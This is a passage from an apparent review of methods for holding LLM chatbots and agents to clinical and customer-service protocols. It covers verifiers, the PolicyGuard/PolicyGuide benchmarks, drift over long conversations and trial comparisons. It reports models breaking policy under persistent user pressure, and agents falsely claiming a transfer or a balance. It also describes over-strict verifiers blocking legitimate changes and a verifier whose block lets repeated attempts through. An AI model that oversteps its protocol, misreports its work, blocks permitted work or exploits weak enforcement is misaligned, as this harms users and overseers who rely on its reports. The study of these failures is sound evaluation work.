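These results are fairly good evidence that a model with a verifier can take a history and mostly withhold advice. They don't show how much the verifier contributed, because the trial didn't test g-AMIE without it. They are much weaker evidence that g-AMIE is better than a clinician. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) points out that Google designed the workflow for AI and that the clinicians had no training in it, so the trial probably underestimates the clinicians significantly. Physicians in particular are used to giving advice as they go. The diagnosis figures also come from an automatic rater that used Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same model g-AMIE uses, although the independent physicians rated g-AMIE's diagnoses higher too.

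One published transcript shows a risk in the ban itself. After hearing g-AMIE's summary, a patient with stomach pain added that she had vomited twice and that it looked like coffee grounds, which can mean bleeding in the stomach. g-AMIE had not asked about this. The third phase worked well here, because inviting her to correct the summary brought out the most important symptom. g-AMIE replied that it could be a sign of something significant. But when the conversation turned to tests, it said that it could not recommend any, that a doctor would review her information, and that she would receive instructions by email.

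A patient who may be bleeding should not have to wait for an email. A verifier that checks only for forbidden advice will not detect a missing urgent referral, so the protocol needs an exception for emergencies and the verifier needs to check that replies follow it. One way to do this is to add a referral line to the reply, as the mental-health rules do.

### What the physicians' review added

The reviewing physicians believed that about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically significant edit. But for g-AMIE's cases, their edits improved the diagnoses in only about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Independent raters also judged that the physicians had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

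As Vedadi and colleagues suggest, part of this may be regression to the mean, because g-AMIE's diagnoses started out better and had more room to get worse. The reviewers also had no special training for the task, and the raters may have disagreed with them. The edits did improve the recommendations for follow-up, and the reviewers were good at correcting invented details. In one note, g-AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then ranked gallbladder inflammation as less likely because that pain was absent. A reviewer would have needed the transcript to catch this error.

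Review took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians', probably because g-AMIE wrote much longer notes, and physicians described the editing as mentally demanding. The trial gives little reason to expect a physician's approval to improve a good draft, but a hospital may need the review anyway so that a licensed person is responsible for the decision. All the patients in the trial were actors, though a later study used AMIE with real patients in a clinic.

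### Checks on a single action

A verifier can also check tool calls, such as those that issue a refund or change a patient's record. Reading the record needs no approval, so the verifier usually runs only when the agent is about to change something.

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) tests such checks on agents that handle radiology documents. Before an agent acts on a document, software checks the action against 11 fixed rules, for example that the sources the agent cites exist and are current. If no rule covers a claim the agent makes about a report's status, the software rejects it by default. In some tests, a language model also checks the action against all the sources available to the agent. The agent receives the reason for each rejection and can revise the action twice.

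In one case, an agent running on GLM-5.3 tried to save an overview of the communication about a CT scan. After the check, it removed a statement from the overview, asked for someone to communicate the patient's pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) in person, and reported that it had finished. With only the ordinary permission checks, the same agent left out a required request for clarification. Omissions are hard to catch this way because an action the agent never attempts cannot trigger a check. But this system also checks the agent's report that the work is complete, so it can still catch a missing step at the end.

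In customer service, whether an action is right can also depend on what the customer said. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, counted 43 requirements in the τ²-bench airline policy and found that 29 depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. For instance, an agent must get a clear yes before booking a flight, but the booking call looks the same whether or not the customer agreed.

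They also calculate how much this matters. Let H be the history of the conversation, A the proposed action, and p(H, A) the probability that the action complies with the policy. A verifier that sees only A has to give the same score to every identical action. If squared error measures the quality of its scores, the smallest possible extra error from not seeing H is

E[Var(p(H, A) | A)]

which is the average variation in p among histories that lead to the same action. Suppose half of all identical booking calls follow a clear yes, so p = 1, and half do not, so p = 0. The best score without the conversation is 0.5, which gives an extra error of 0.25. A verifier that reads the conversation can avoid this error entirely.

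The PolicyGuard verifier pauses each tool call that would change the database. A second model receives the call, the policy, a checklist for that tool, and the whole conversation. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then allows or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent the next step, such as offering insurance and asking for confirmation.

Kang and colleagues used the same model as agent and verifier. They compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, a verifier made of ordinary code that has no access to the conversation. The table gives pass^4, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds four times in a row, for the 50 airline tasks.

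| Model | No verifier | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

ToolGuard made two of the three agents worse because it blocked too many legitimate changes. Most of PolicyGuard's gain came from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse. With PolicyGuard, all three agents passed every one of these tasks four times in a row. On the 26 tasks that required a permitted change, Sonnet passed two more with PolicyGuard, and the other models gained none. PolicyGuard therefore stopped departures from policy while causing few failures overall, but it did little to help the agents complete permitted requests.

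PolicyGuard also helped when simulated customers insisted that a supervisor had already approved their request. Under this pressure, pass^4 on the refusal tasks was 0.875 with PolicyGuard, down from 1.00, and 0.75 without it.

### When the verifier is wrong

PolicyGuard sometimes blocked valid actions by applying its checklist too literally. In one task, a customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the Gemini verifier rejected the confirmation because it was not the single word "yes". The agent completed this task in all four attempts without a verifier, but only once with PolicyGuard. In another task, the verifier required a formal offer of insurance after the customer had already declined it, and successes fell from four to two.

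GPT 5.4 wrote the checklists from the airline's policy, and Kang and colleagues compared them with the policy by hand. The checklists fully covered 34 of the 43 requirements, partly covered eight, and left out one. Five of the 48 checklist items were stricter than the policy, and the checklists repeatedly listed three free bags where the policy allows four. The verifier also received the policy itself, which limits the effect of these errors, but it may still follow the checklist when the two conflict. Someone who knows the policy should review a generated checklist as carefully as any other approved content.

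The verifier also passed some invalid actions because it accepted the agent's claims. In one conversation, the agent claimed that a gift card had a $200 balance and would cover a $192 fare difference. The verifier accepted this, but the booking software rejected the payment because the balance was too low. In another, the verifier accepted a flight that did not exist. The airline's software prevented harm in both cases, as a database with its own rules often will. A verifier that could look up balances and flights itself would depend less on the agent's claims.

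A verifier that runs on the same model as the agent may miss more of the agent's violations, because it may misread the same clauses of the policy. If the agent breaks the policy in a share a of conversations, and the verifier misses a share m of those violations, then a × m of the conversations still contain one. For example, if the agent breaks the policy in 10% of conversations, a verifier that misses a tenth of the violations leaves 1%, while one that misses half leaves 5%.

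There is little evidence on whether a judge is more likely to miss violations by agents from its own model family. Im's GPT-4.1-mini judge approved all 11 confirmed forbidden changes by agents from the same family, but an equally weak judge from another company might have missed them too. Kang and colleagues never paired an agent with another company's verifier, but they found that a separate call to the same model works better than asking the agent to check itself. With the same policy and checklist, self-checking raised GPT 5.4's pass^4 from 0.46 to 0.50, while PolicyGuard's separate call raised it to 0.58. An operator can still reduce the risk of shared mistakes by using a different model as the judge, or by checking arithmetic and fixed conditions with ordinary code.

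### Guiding a whole procedure

PolicyGuard barely helped outside the airline tasks. With GPT 5.4, pass^4 rose from 0.596 to 0.605 in retail and from 0.193 to 0.202 in telecom. Many telecom tasks require the agent to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to change on their phone, and confirm that it worked. The customer makes the changes, so the agent may skip several steps without making a tool call that PolicyGuard would check.

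*PolicyGuide*, by the same researchers, proves a general condition for avoiding this. To guarantee that a procedure stays valid, even a perfect verifier must run before every action that could be the first to depart from it. If a debt collector reveals a debt before checking who is on the line, a later check can stop the next action but cannot undo the disclosure.

PolicyGuide therefore runs before the agent answers each user message. It finds the first unfinished step of each open request in its workflow graph and prompts the agent to complete it. If the agent tries to make a change that the graph does not yet allow, software intercepts the call and runs PolicyGuide again.

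The table gives pass^4 with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, and GPT 4.1 playing the customers.

| Domain | No verifier | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Retail | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Telecom | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Mean | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Nearly all of PolicyGuide's advantage over PolicyGuard comes from telecom, where 27 of the 50 requirements depend on the order of steps, compared with only 3 of the 71 in retail and airline combined. The retail gain is small enough that it could be due to chance. On airline tasks, PolicyGuide was better than PolicyGuard at completing permitted changes but slightly worse at preventing forbidden ones. An operator whose procedure is mostly a list of conditions for one action may therefore need only PolicyGuard, the simpler verifier.

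The graph and the separate guide were both necessary for the largest gain. On 40 telecom tasks, the agent alone scored 0.25. It scored 0.325 with the graph in its prompt, 0.35 with a guide that used the policy text without a graph, and 0.675 with a guide that used the graph.

Even with PolicyGuide, the agent often reached the right outcome without following the procedure. Two of the researchers independently worked out which steps the telecom policy requires and in what order, then agreed on a final set of rules. In 160 conversations, the agent with PolicyGuide reached the right outcome 142 times, but more than a third of those conversations broke the procedure. That left 90 conversations (56.2%) with both the right outcome and every required step in the right order. The share was much lower without a verifier (17.5%) and with PolicyGuard (13.1%).

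Of the 18 conversations with the wrong outcome, ten ended because the guide told the agent to transfer the customer to a person when the policy still offered a repair. In the other eight, the agent said it needed to transfer the customer but never did. Transfers to a person therefore need checking like any other step, even though they are meant to be the safe way out of the loop.

PolicyGuide also enforces its decisions less firmly than its term for them, "authorization", suggests. After it blocks one forbidden change, it lets further attempts through until the user's next message, so that the agent can correct itself without repeated interruptions. In a stress test that forced the agent to repeat a blocked change immediately, all 182 repeats went through. This is closer to the "Pretty Please" enforcement that Baracaldo criticizes than to access control. For refunds or medical records, the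 software should keep blocking the change until the verifier approves it.

### Delay and expense

PolicyGuard costs little because it checks an average airline conversation only once or twice. With GPT 5.4, it added about one cent and 13 seconds to a conversation that took 32 seconds without it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it added 45 seconds. Using the smaller GPT 5.4-mini to check GPT 5.4's actions removed nearly all the delay but reduced pass^4 from 0.58 to 0.52. That is still better than no verifier, and many operators would probably accept the lower score to avoid the delay.

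PolicyGuide costs much more, at $0.34 to $0.56 per conversation, because it runs 7 to 11 times and writes out its reasoning about every open request. It also made conversations take about five and a half times as long. The average retail conversation went from 35 seconds to more than three minutes, even though the simulated customers needed no time to think or type. PolicyGuide would be a poor use of money in retail, where it hardly improved the results. It makes more sense for a telecom help desk with long repair procedures, provided customers are typing and not waiting on the phone.

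## Whether fidelity lasts through long conversations

Most of the tests described so far used short conversations or looked only at the final result. A therapy session or a repair call can run to dozens of turns, and a chatbot that follows its protocol at turn 3 may have stopped by turn 50.

### How errors build up

Let hₜ be the chance that the chatbot makes an error at turn t, given that it has made none before. The chance that it gets through T turns without an error is

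P(no error through turn T) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T) = ∏ₜ (1 − hₜ)

If hₜ is always 1%, this is 82% after 20 turns and 37% after 100. The figure falls only because a longer conversation gives the chatbot more chances to go wrong. Drift is a rise in hₜ itself, which may continue throughout the conversation or level off.

| Error rate per turn | No error through 20 turns | No error through 100 turns |
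|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 82% | 37% |
| Rises by 0.1 points each turn | 81% | 0.5% |
| Rises by 0.1 points each turn to 2%, then stays there | 81% | 16% |

A test that stops at turn 20 and counts only error-free conversations cannot distinguish a chatbot whose error rate is rising from one whose rate is steady. This affects the choice of remedy, because repeating the instructions makes most sense when the rate is rising, while a steady rate calls for a better model or a check on each reply.

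Even if a model's error rate stays constant, the chance that it has made at least one error grows with each turn, so a low success rate over a long conversation doesn't by itself show drift. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) had six models run interactive stories based on 100 films and measured how long each kept to the plot's commitments. The best, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without a conflict in 42% of its stories. A constant error rate of 4.2% per turn would give the same figure, with an average of about 23 turns before the first conflict. GPT-5.2 averaged 33, so its error rate probably fell after the early turns, or some stories were much easier than others.

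The formula works less well for omissions than for departures, because a chatbot can still supply a missing step later. Researchers therefore usually count omissions once per session.

### The voice assistant for older adults

The main evidence from real users comes from Viranda and colleagues, whose voice assistant held 473 sessions with 80 older adults over three days, totaling 9,183 turns. The assistant ran on a December 2024 version of GPT-4o, with the protocol for each session in its prompt. The study had no control group.

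Each participant had up to six sessions. Two were check-ins, in which the assistant asked only about mood or memory and was not supposed to give advice. In the others, it taught memory strategies, helped the participant plan physical or social activities, or guided them through memories of their past. GPT-5.4-mini then labelled 449 of the sessions for the required structural steps, the components taken from the underlying therapies or assessments, and any turns in which the assistant departed from the protocol. The table gives the observed averages.

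| Session | Turns | Structural steps delivered | Therapy or assessment components delivered | Assistant turns with a departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health check-in | 16.7 | 94.0% | 90.4% | 7.9% |
| Memory check-in | 15.3 | 94.6% | 91.9% | 11.5% |
| Memory skills | 25.0 | 67.7% | 79.8% | 11.4% |
| Physical wellness | 20.0 | 69.1% | 53.9% | 24.4% |
| Social wellness | 18.0 | 72.1% | 58.8% | 5.2% |
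| Reminiscence | 21.2 | 88.5% | 84.9% | 2.0% |

By these figures, omissions were the larger problem, especially in the physical and social sessions, where the assistant left out more than 40% of the therapy components. Human helpers also left out components in a trial of remote support for Polish migrant workers, *Effectiveness of a scalable, remotely delivered stepped-care intervention for psychological distress*. They delivered 91.2% of the required components in one kind of call and 82.0% in another. The comparison is rough because the protocols and checklists were different, but it suggests that the assistant was close to the human helpers in the check-ins and reminiscence and well below them in the physical and social sessions.

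The content of the protocol probably explains the omissions better than session length does. The shortest sessions were the most complete, but the reminiscence sessions were longer than the social ones and left out much less. A check-in is a series of questions, while the physical and social sessions require the assistant to draw out a person's motivation and turn it into a plan.

The departures look more like drift, since in five of the six session types they were rarer at the start and peaked later. In the physical wellness sessions, they rose from 3% of the assistant's turns in the first tenth of the session to 38% (confidence interval 25% to 50%) between 60% and 70% of the way through. But these sessions also move from talking about habits to planning changes, which gives the assistant more opportunities to overstep its role, and 49 of their 65 runs of departures included a boundary violation.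 Departures also became less common after the peak, which is hard to explain if the assistant was steadily drifting from its instructions. Viranda and colleagues did not formally test the timing.

The departures came in clusters. They occurred in 10.5% of the assistant's turns overall, and each session had about ten of those turns. If the departures had been independent, about two-thirds of the sessions would have contained at least one, but only 36% did. A typical run of departures lasted two turns, so stopping the first one might prevent another.

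These figures depend on an automatic labeller that was not good at finding departures. One of the researchers annotated 12 more sessions without seeing its labels, and settled the final human labels with a colleague. The labeller found only 15 of the 30 turns that the humans counted as departures, although all 15 were correct. If it missed half of the departures in the other sessions too, the true rate would be about 21%. On a separate set of 36 sessions it did not undercount on average, but its rates for individual sessions hardly agreed with the human ones (an intraclass correlation of 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement). It was better at detecting omissions, with correlations of 0.82 for structural steps and 0.74 for therapy and assessment components in the 12 sessions. The finding that the assistant left out a lot is therefore fairly reliable, much more so than the finding that it seldom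 departed from the protocol.

The study also can't show whether fidelity changed over the three days, because each day had its own types of session.

### A therapy chatbot with simulated patients

Kuhlmeier and colleagues avoided the problem with the labeller by using clinicians as raters, but their study included no real patients. GPT-4o simulated 48 young people with depression, based on psychotherapy training cases that the researchers varied by traits such as severity, openness to suggestions and attitude to chatbots. Ten clinicians, eight of them advanced trainees, rated the behavioural activation sessions on the Quality of Behavioral Activation Scale, which has 14 items scored from 0 to 6. A score of 3 or more counts as satisfactory.

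The chatbot averaged 4.03 and was satisfactory on 13 of the 14 items. It did best at assessing mood (5.42) and planning activities (4.98), and worst at explaining positive reinforcement (2.92) and helping the patient monitor how activities affect mood (3.02). The clinicians' main criticism was of its clinical reasoning. It often failed to consider whether an activity or reward was realistic or suitable for the patient.

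Kuhlmeier and colleagues also report that the chatbot completed all seven phases in every session. This is encouraging because a chatbot that drifted badly would probably have skipped the later phases. But the chatbot marked the start of each phase itself, and the researchers confirmed completion by looking for these markers or the one that ended the session. The markers show only that the chatbot reached a phase, so they don't measure how well it carried the phase out. Positive reinforcement has its own phase, for example, but explaining it was the only item that fell below the satisfactory level.

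The simulated patients made the task easier than it would be in a clinic. Clinicians rated them 2.75 out of 6 for authenticity and only 1.23 for difficulty, and noted that the patients were often very compliant. Only one clinician rated each session, and nobody scored early and late turns separately. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a model with a detailed prompt can take a cooperative patient through a whole protocol, but weak evidence about whether it drifts from the protocol when a patient resists or changes the subject.

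### Drift in laboratory tests

Much of the concern about drift goes back to an experiment that Li and colleagues published in 2024. As *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) recounts, they had LLaMA-2-70B chat with itself and found that it drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds. The model came out in 2023, so this result is now mostly of historical interest, but the proposed explanation still influences how people try to prevent drift.

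Li and colleagues hypothesized that models follow a system prompt less closely in long conversations because their attention to it decays. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. The model scores each earlier token for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, so every new token takes a share from the older ones. If all the scores were equal, a 500-token system prompt would have half of the attention after 500 tokens of conversation and 5% after 9,500. Real models give some tokens much higher scores than others, so a relevant instruction can keep its influence in a long conversation.

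Later tests disagree about how much today's models drift. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each with 11 models, most of them open-weight. The users asked everyday questions and set rules for the replies, such as avoiding pronouns. When a user set one rule at the start, the models' average accuracy in following it fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three rules set together and by 63% with three rules added one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost 25% and 40% in those two conditions and up to 12% in the easier ones.

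When the user replaced a rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even 40 turns into the conversation. This suggests that distance from the instruction matters more than the conversation's total length, so reminders will probably work. However, accuracy often fell faster after the replacement than it had after the first turn.

Some of the decline with a single rule may have occurred because, when a conversation grew too long for a model to process, the software dropped the oldest turns, which could include the rule itself. This can't explain everything, because accuracy also fell by an average of 27% in a condition where every active rule was at most 15 turns old.

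*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) found much less drift in seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. To pass, a reply had to follow an earlier rule and answer the current question. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, and changed little in between. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the 79 failures, and its success rate was already down to 64% by turn 3.

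They then tested the other six models in longer conversations, using rules about numbers, formats and logic. The models complied 94.4% of the time at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. With 72 replies at each point, the drop at turn 50 amounts to three or four replies and could easily be due to chance.

Zhu and Yuan's more useful finding is that the models could usually still state the rules they had broken. After each failure, they asked the model to state the rule at the same point in a copy of the conversation, and it could in 70 of the 79 cases. At turn 50, the models could still state every rule about numbers but broke five of 24, each time by miscounting within the reply. A model can miscount in its first reply too, so these errors may have little to do with the length of the conversation. The paper's breakdown by type of rule is less reliable, because some of it conflicts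 with the overall scores. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, scores 98.4% overall but no more than 96% on any type.

The results are reasonably consistent with each other if small and older models drift more than large recent ones. That would matter to operators who need a small model they can run on their own hardware, such as the clients of the Thai debt-collection system. But even strong models may have trouble when each answer depends on all the earlier ones. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) tested four open-weight models on logic problems that build up over several turns. The models rarely contradicted themselves when given structured feedback, but they still lost earlier commitments, and did so more often as the conversation went on.

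### Remembering facts for 200 turns

The longest of these tests also had the most reassuring result. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave models 12 facts and instructions, such as a project's codename, at the start of a conversation. Each user message then contained 400 to 800 words of irrelevant text, some of it contradicting the facts. A DeepSeek model still had all 12 right after 200 turns. GPT-4o had made no mistakes when the researchers stopped its test at turn 142.

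This is good evidence that a model can retain a fact through a long conversation, but weaker evidence that it can keep following a procedure. The models had to summarize the session or answer a question about it at each turn, and GPT-4o often restated the important facts word for word, so each summary served as a reminder. A refund desk or a therapist would not repeat the whole protocol in every message.

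Ma and Liu also found that the same models omitted requested content from single replies. GPT-4o listed only five challenges in aligning AI with human values when asked for at least eight. A model can therefore recall every fact after 142 turns and still omit part of a task in its first reply, so a memory test is a poor way to check for omissions.

### Whether drift levels off

If drift levels off, an operator could measure the error rate once it has settled and plan around it. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that this is what usually happens. At each turn they measured the divergence Dₜ between the token probabilities of a test model and those of GPT-4.1, which stood in for a model that keeps to its goal. They describe the change from one turn to the next as

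Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

where g is the systematic tendency to drift or recover, η is random variation and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g is negative when D is high and positive when D is low, the divergence settles around the level where g is zero.

To estimate that level, they fitted a straight line to the changes in D, Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ. If b is negative, high values tend to come down again, and the equilibrium is −a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B simulating a customer, the equilibrium was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them.

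The evidence for an equilibrium is fairly weak. The conversations lasted only about eight to ten turns, so a slow rise would be hard to see. The fitted line can also suggest an equilibrium where there isn't one. If divergence rises slowly but varies a lot at random, a lower value will usually follow an unusually high one, and that alone can make b negative. Divergence is also a poor measure of fidelity, since a model can differ from GPT-4.1 in its wording and still follow the protocol, or settle at a level where it often breaks the protocol.

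Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about their day at school. Four models rated the student's symptoms after every four turns on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns and was still falling at the end.

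This effect is large in recent models, but drift may not explain all of it. A student who has already described losing their homework has less reason to mention it again, and the raters saw only the latest four turns. Playing a role also differs from following a procedure. The result is most relevant where a protocol requires a model to act against its habits, such as when exposure therapy rules out comforting the patient.

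### Pressure from the user

Some users keep asking for what the protocol forbids, and this persistence may matter much more than the number of turns. Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence in *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE*. They wrote 300 policies for chatbots in 30 industries and put each in the system prompt. They tested 1,100 prohibitions from these policies in three ways: with a single forbidden request, with a forbidden request after two to four permitted ones, and with a simulated user who adapted to the chatbot's replies and kept pressing for up to seven turns. The table gives the percentage of clear violations.

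| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| After ordinary turns | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Persistent pressure | 25.1 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 84.4 |

A few ordinary turns made almost no difference to how often models violated the protocol, except for Llama 3.1 8B, but persistent pressure made violations many times more common. An operator who tests a chatbot only with cooperative users would therefore greatly underestimate how often it violates the protocol under pressure.

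The figures for persistent pressure overstate the risk of any one conversation, because the simulated user had up to five approaches for each prohibition and the researchers counted a failure if any of them worked. If the five were independent and equally effective, GPT-4o would have failed in about 6% of individual conversations and Qwen3 8B in about 31%. GPT-4o's 6% is still about 30 times its rate for a single request. The automatic judge agreed only moderately with human annotators on a small sample of GPT-4o's replies (a kappa of 0.51), and all six models are from 2024 or 2025.

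Users can push a model away from its protocol without meaning to. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* reports that Lu and colleagues (2026) found models drifted from their usual assistant character particularly in conversations with vulnerable users. Zhu and Yuan report that most failures to keep up an assigned role followed emotional messages. Many users of a therapy chatbot will be vulnerable or upset, so clinical tests should include conversations with users like these.

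### Repeating the instructions

The simplest remedy is to repeat the model's instructions. Kuhlmeier and colleagues repeated their format instructions at the end of the system prompt to reduce drift, but did not test the chatbot without the repetition. The repeated instructions also come before the conversation, so they get further from the next reply as the session continues. A reminder inserted during the conversation stays closer.

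Dongre and colleagues inserted reminders of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. Divergence fell by up to 30%, and a model's ratings of the replies rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points out of 5. In some cases drift resumed after the reminder.

Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations. Some models received a two-sentence prompt to remember their role, and others received the full description again. For others, a separate model compared the student's latest behavior with its behavior at the start and wrote a short instruction about what had changed. The percentages in the table compare the rate of decline after the reminders could take effect.

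| Intervention | First score | Final score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder at fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full description at fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Specific instruction when behavior changed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Sending the short reminder or the full description only after the monitoring detected a change was not clearly better than sending it on a schedule. The monitoring was more useful for identifying what to correct.

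The 87% figure is probably too optimistic. The researchers measured success on the same 18-item ADHD scale that they gave, with the student's ratings, to the model that wrote the specific instructions. Scoring the conversations on a different measure would be fairer. But specific instructions suit a protocol well, because the chatbot should complete a checklist of required steps. Telling the model that it has not yet asked about obstacles is more useful than telling it to remember its instructions.

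The reminders also wore off quickly. Each one applied to only one reply, and the students' scores fell by about five points between measurements with no reminder in between, but fell little or not at all when there was one. The five-point figure includes the early decline before any reminders, so it exaggerates the difference. Still, an operator who relies on reminders should probably send them often.

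### Keeping the state outside the model

Software can also store the rules and the progress of the conversation and supply them before each reply, so the model does not have to find them in the transcript. The dialogue managers described earlier do this for the steps of a procedure. Zhu and Yuan tested a simpler version, which puts a list of the active rules before each request and can check the reply against them. It improved compliance by up to 24.4 points on rules that stayed the same throughout. The list alone recovered 62% of the lost compliance and made the text only 13% longer.

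But the list has to be correct. When the user had changed a rule and the software still supplied the old one, the models followed the old rule in 74.3% of cases, and updating the list reduced this to zero. This is a minor risk for a fixed protocol, but a chatbot that stores a patient's symptoms or a customer's choices needs a reliable way to update them.

*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system that keeps standing instructions separate from the chat history. In its worked example, the user asks for every reply to begin with the letter r. The model does this in turn 1 but fails in turn 4, with or without the system. By turn 10, only the model with the system begins its reply with r again. One example is very weak evidence of a benefit. The failure in turn 4 also shows that a model may not follow an instruction it has been given, and Zhu and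 Yuan likewise found that models could usually state the rules they had just broken. The operator therefore still needs a dialogue manager or a verifier for any step that must not fail.

### Steering and training

Steering changes the numbers inside the model as it generates text. *DIAL* (2026) uses it to control how strongly a model follows an instruction. The method starts from the model's probability for each token without the instruction, p₀, and with it, p₁, and combines them as

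p(v) ∝ p₀(v)^(1 − α) × p₁(v)^α

An α of 1 gives the ordinary prompted model, and a higher value strengthens the instruction. Suppose a model delivering exposure therapy can either comfort the patient or ask about their distress. The probability of comfort is 0.8 without the instruction and 0.5 with it. At α = 2, the weights are 0.5² / 0.8 ≈ 0.31 for comfort and 0.5² / 0.2 = 1.25 for the question, so the probability of comfort falls to 0.2.

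Computing both sets of probabilities would double the work for each token, so the researchers trained a small add-on to imitate the result. With the add-on, the model ran at 96% to 99% of its normal speed. An operator could in principle raise α as a conversation goes on to counter drift, but the combined probabilities produce less coherent text when α is above 2. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial providers don't offer, and it can't specify which step of a protocol comes next.

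Other researchers have changed the model itself. Leins and colleagues cite two examples. A method from Li and colleagues guarantees the system prompt a minimum share of attention, and Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning over several turns to reduce inconsistency in assigned roles by more than 55%. Both approaches address drift more directly than reminders do, but they require retraining or access to the model's weights. Neither addresses the starting error rate, which may be the larger problem with recent models.

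### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have compared different ways of holding a chatbot to the same protocol over many turns or several weeks. Randomized trials of chatbots based on language models were designed to answer other questions. For example, in *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 258 people to one session with a relationship-support chatbot or to a writing task. Such a trial can show whether the chatbot helped, but not whether a dialogue manager would have kept it closer to its protocol than a prompt did.

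A useful trial would randomly assign people to versions of one chatbot that differ only in the method of control, and have human raters score omissions and departures from the protocol in early and late sessions. It should also record what the users do. The design of *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) is worth copying because it separates the effect of conversation length from the effect of user pressure. In one condition the user only says "Continue" for six turns, and in another the user makes increasingly demanding requests, also for six turns.

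The trial would have to be large to detect rare errors. Ruling out a 1% error rate at turn 50 would take about 300 conversations with no error at that turn, by the same arithmetic as for the anemia protocol. Zhu and Yuan had 72 replies at turn 50, and the older adults' sessions averaged fewer than 20 turns.

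## What constraint costs in usefulness

Tighter control can add unnecessary turns, as it did in the catheter chatbot, or block acceptable replies, as verifiers sometimes do. Operators also need to know whether it makes people find the service less helpful or stop using it. The best way to find out is to give similar people the same service under looser and tighter control. A few studies have done this, mostly in health, and nearly all were small and short.

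### Woebot with and without a language model

Woebot Health, whose therapy chatbot was originally fully scripted, ran the best-controlled comparison. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 160 American adults to two weeks with one of two versions of Woebot for mood and anxiety. The scripted version was given to 79 people, and the other 81 got a version in which a language model generated some of the text. Neither the participants nor the study's statistician knew who had which version.

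Both versions had the same few features. Woebot asked how the user felt and why, and checked that it had understood. A user in a low mood then worked on challenging a negative thought, while a user in a good mood listed three things they were grateful for.

The model had little freedom within these exercises. A classifier screened every message. If it detected possible self-harm, the app offered helplines and didn't pass the message to the model. Another classifier steered off-topic messages back to the exercise. The prompt prohibited diagnosis and medical advice, and software checked each reply for correct format and banned words before the user saw it. The trial therefore compares a script with a slightly looser one, and can't show what an unconstrained chatbot would have added.

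| Average result | Scripted | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (8 to 32) | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Bond with the chatbot at the end (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| User's problem understood correctly | 69% | 98% |
| Days of use | 9 | 10 |
| Sessions | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Exchanges | 342 | 267 |

Users reported that the scripted version misunderstood almost a third of the problems they described, yet they were about as satisfied with it as users were with the generative version, possibly because a wrong guess added only an exchange or two. Campellone and colleagues suggest that the generative version may have been more efficient, since it understood more in fewer exchanges. But people may have exchanged more messages with the scripted version because they liked using it, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

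The trial was too small to detect modest differences. Satisfaction scores varied enough that the true difference could be about two points in either direction. The researchers did not report symptoms, so the results don't show whether either version helped. Two weeks is also too short to find out whether people tire of a script.

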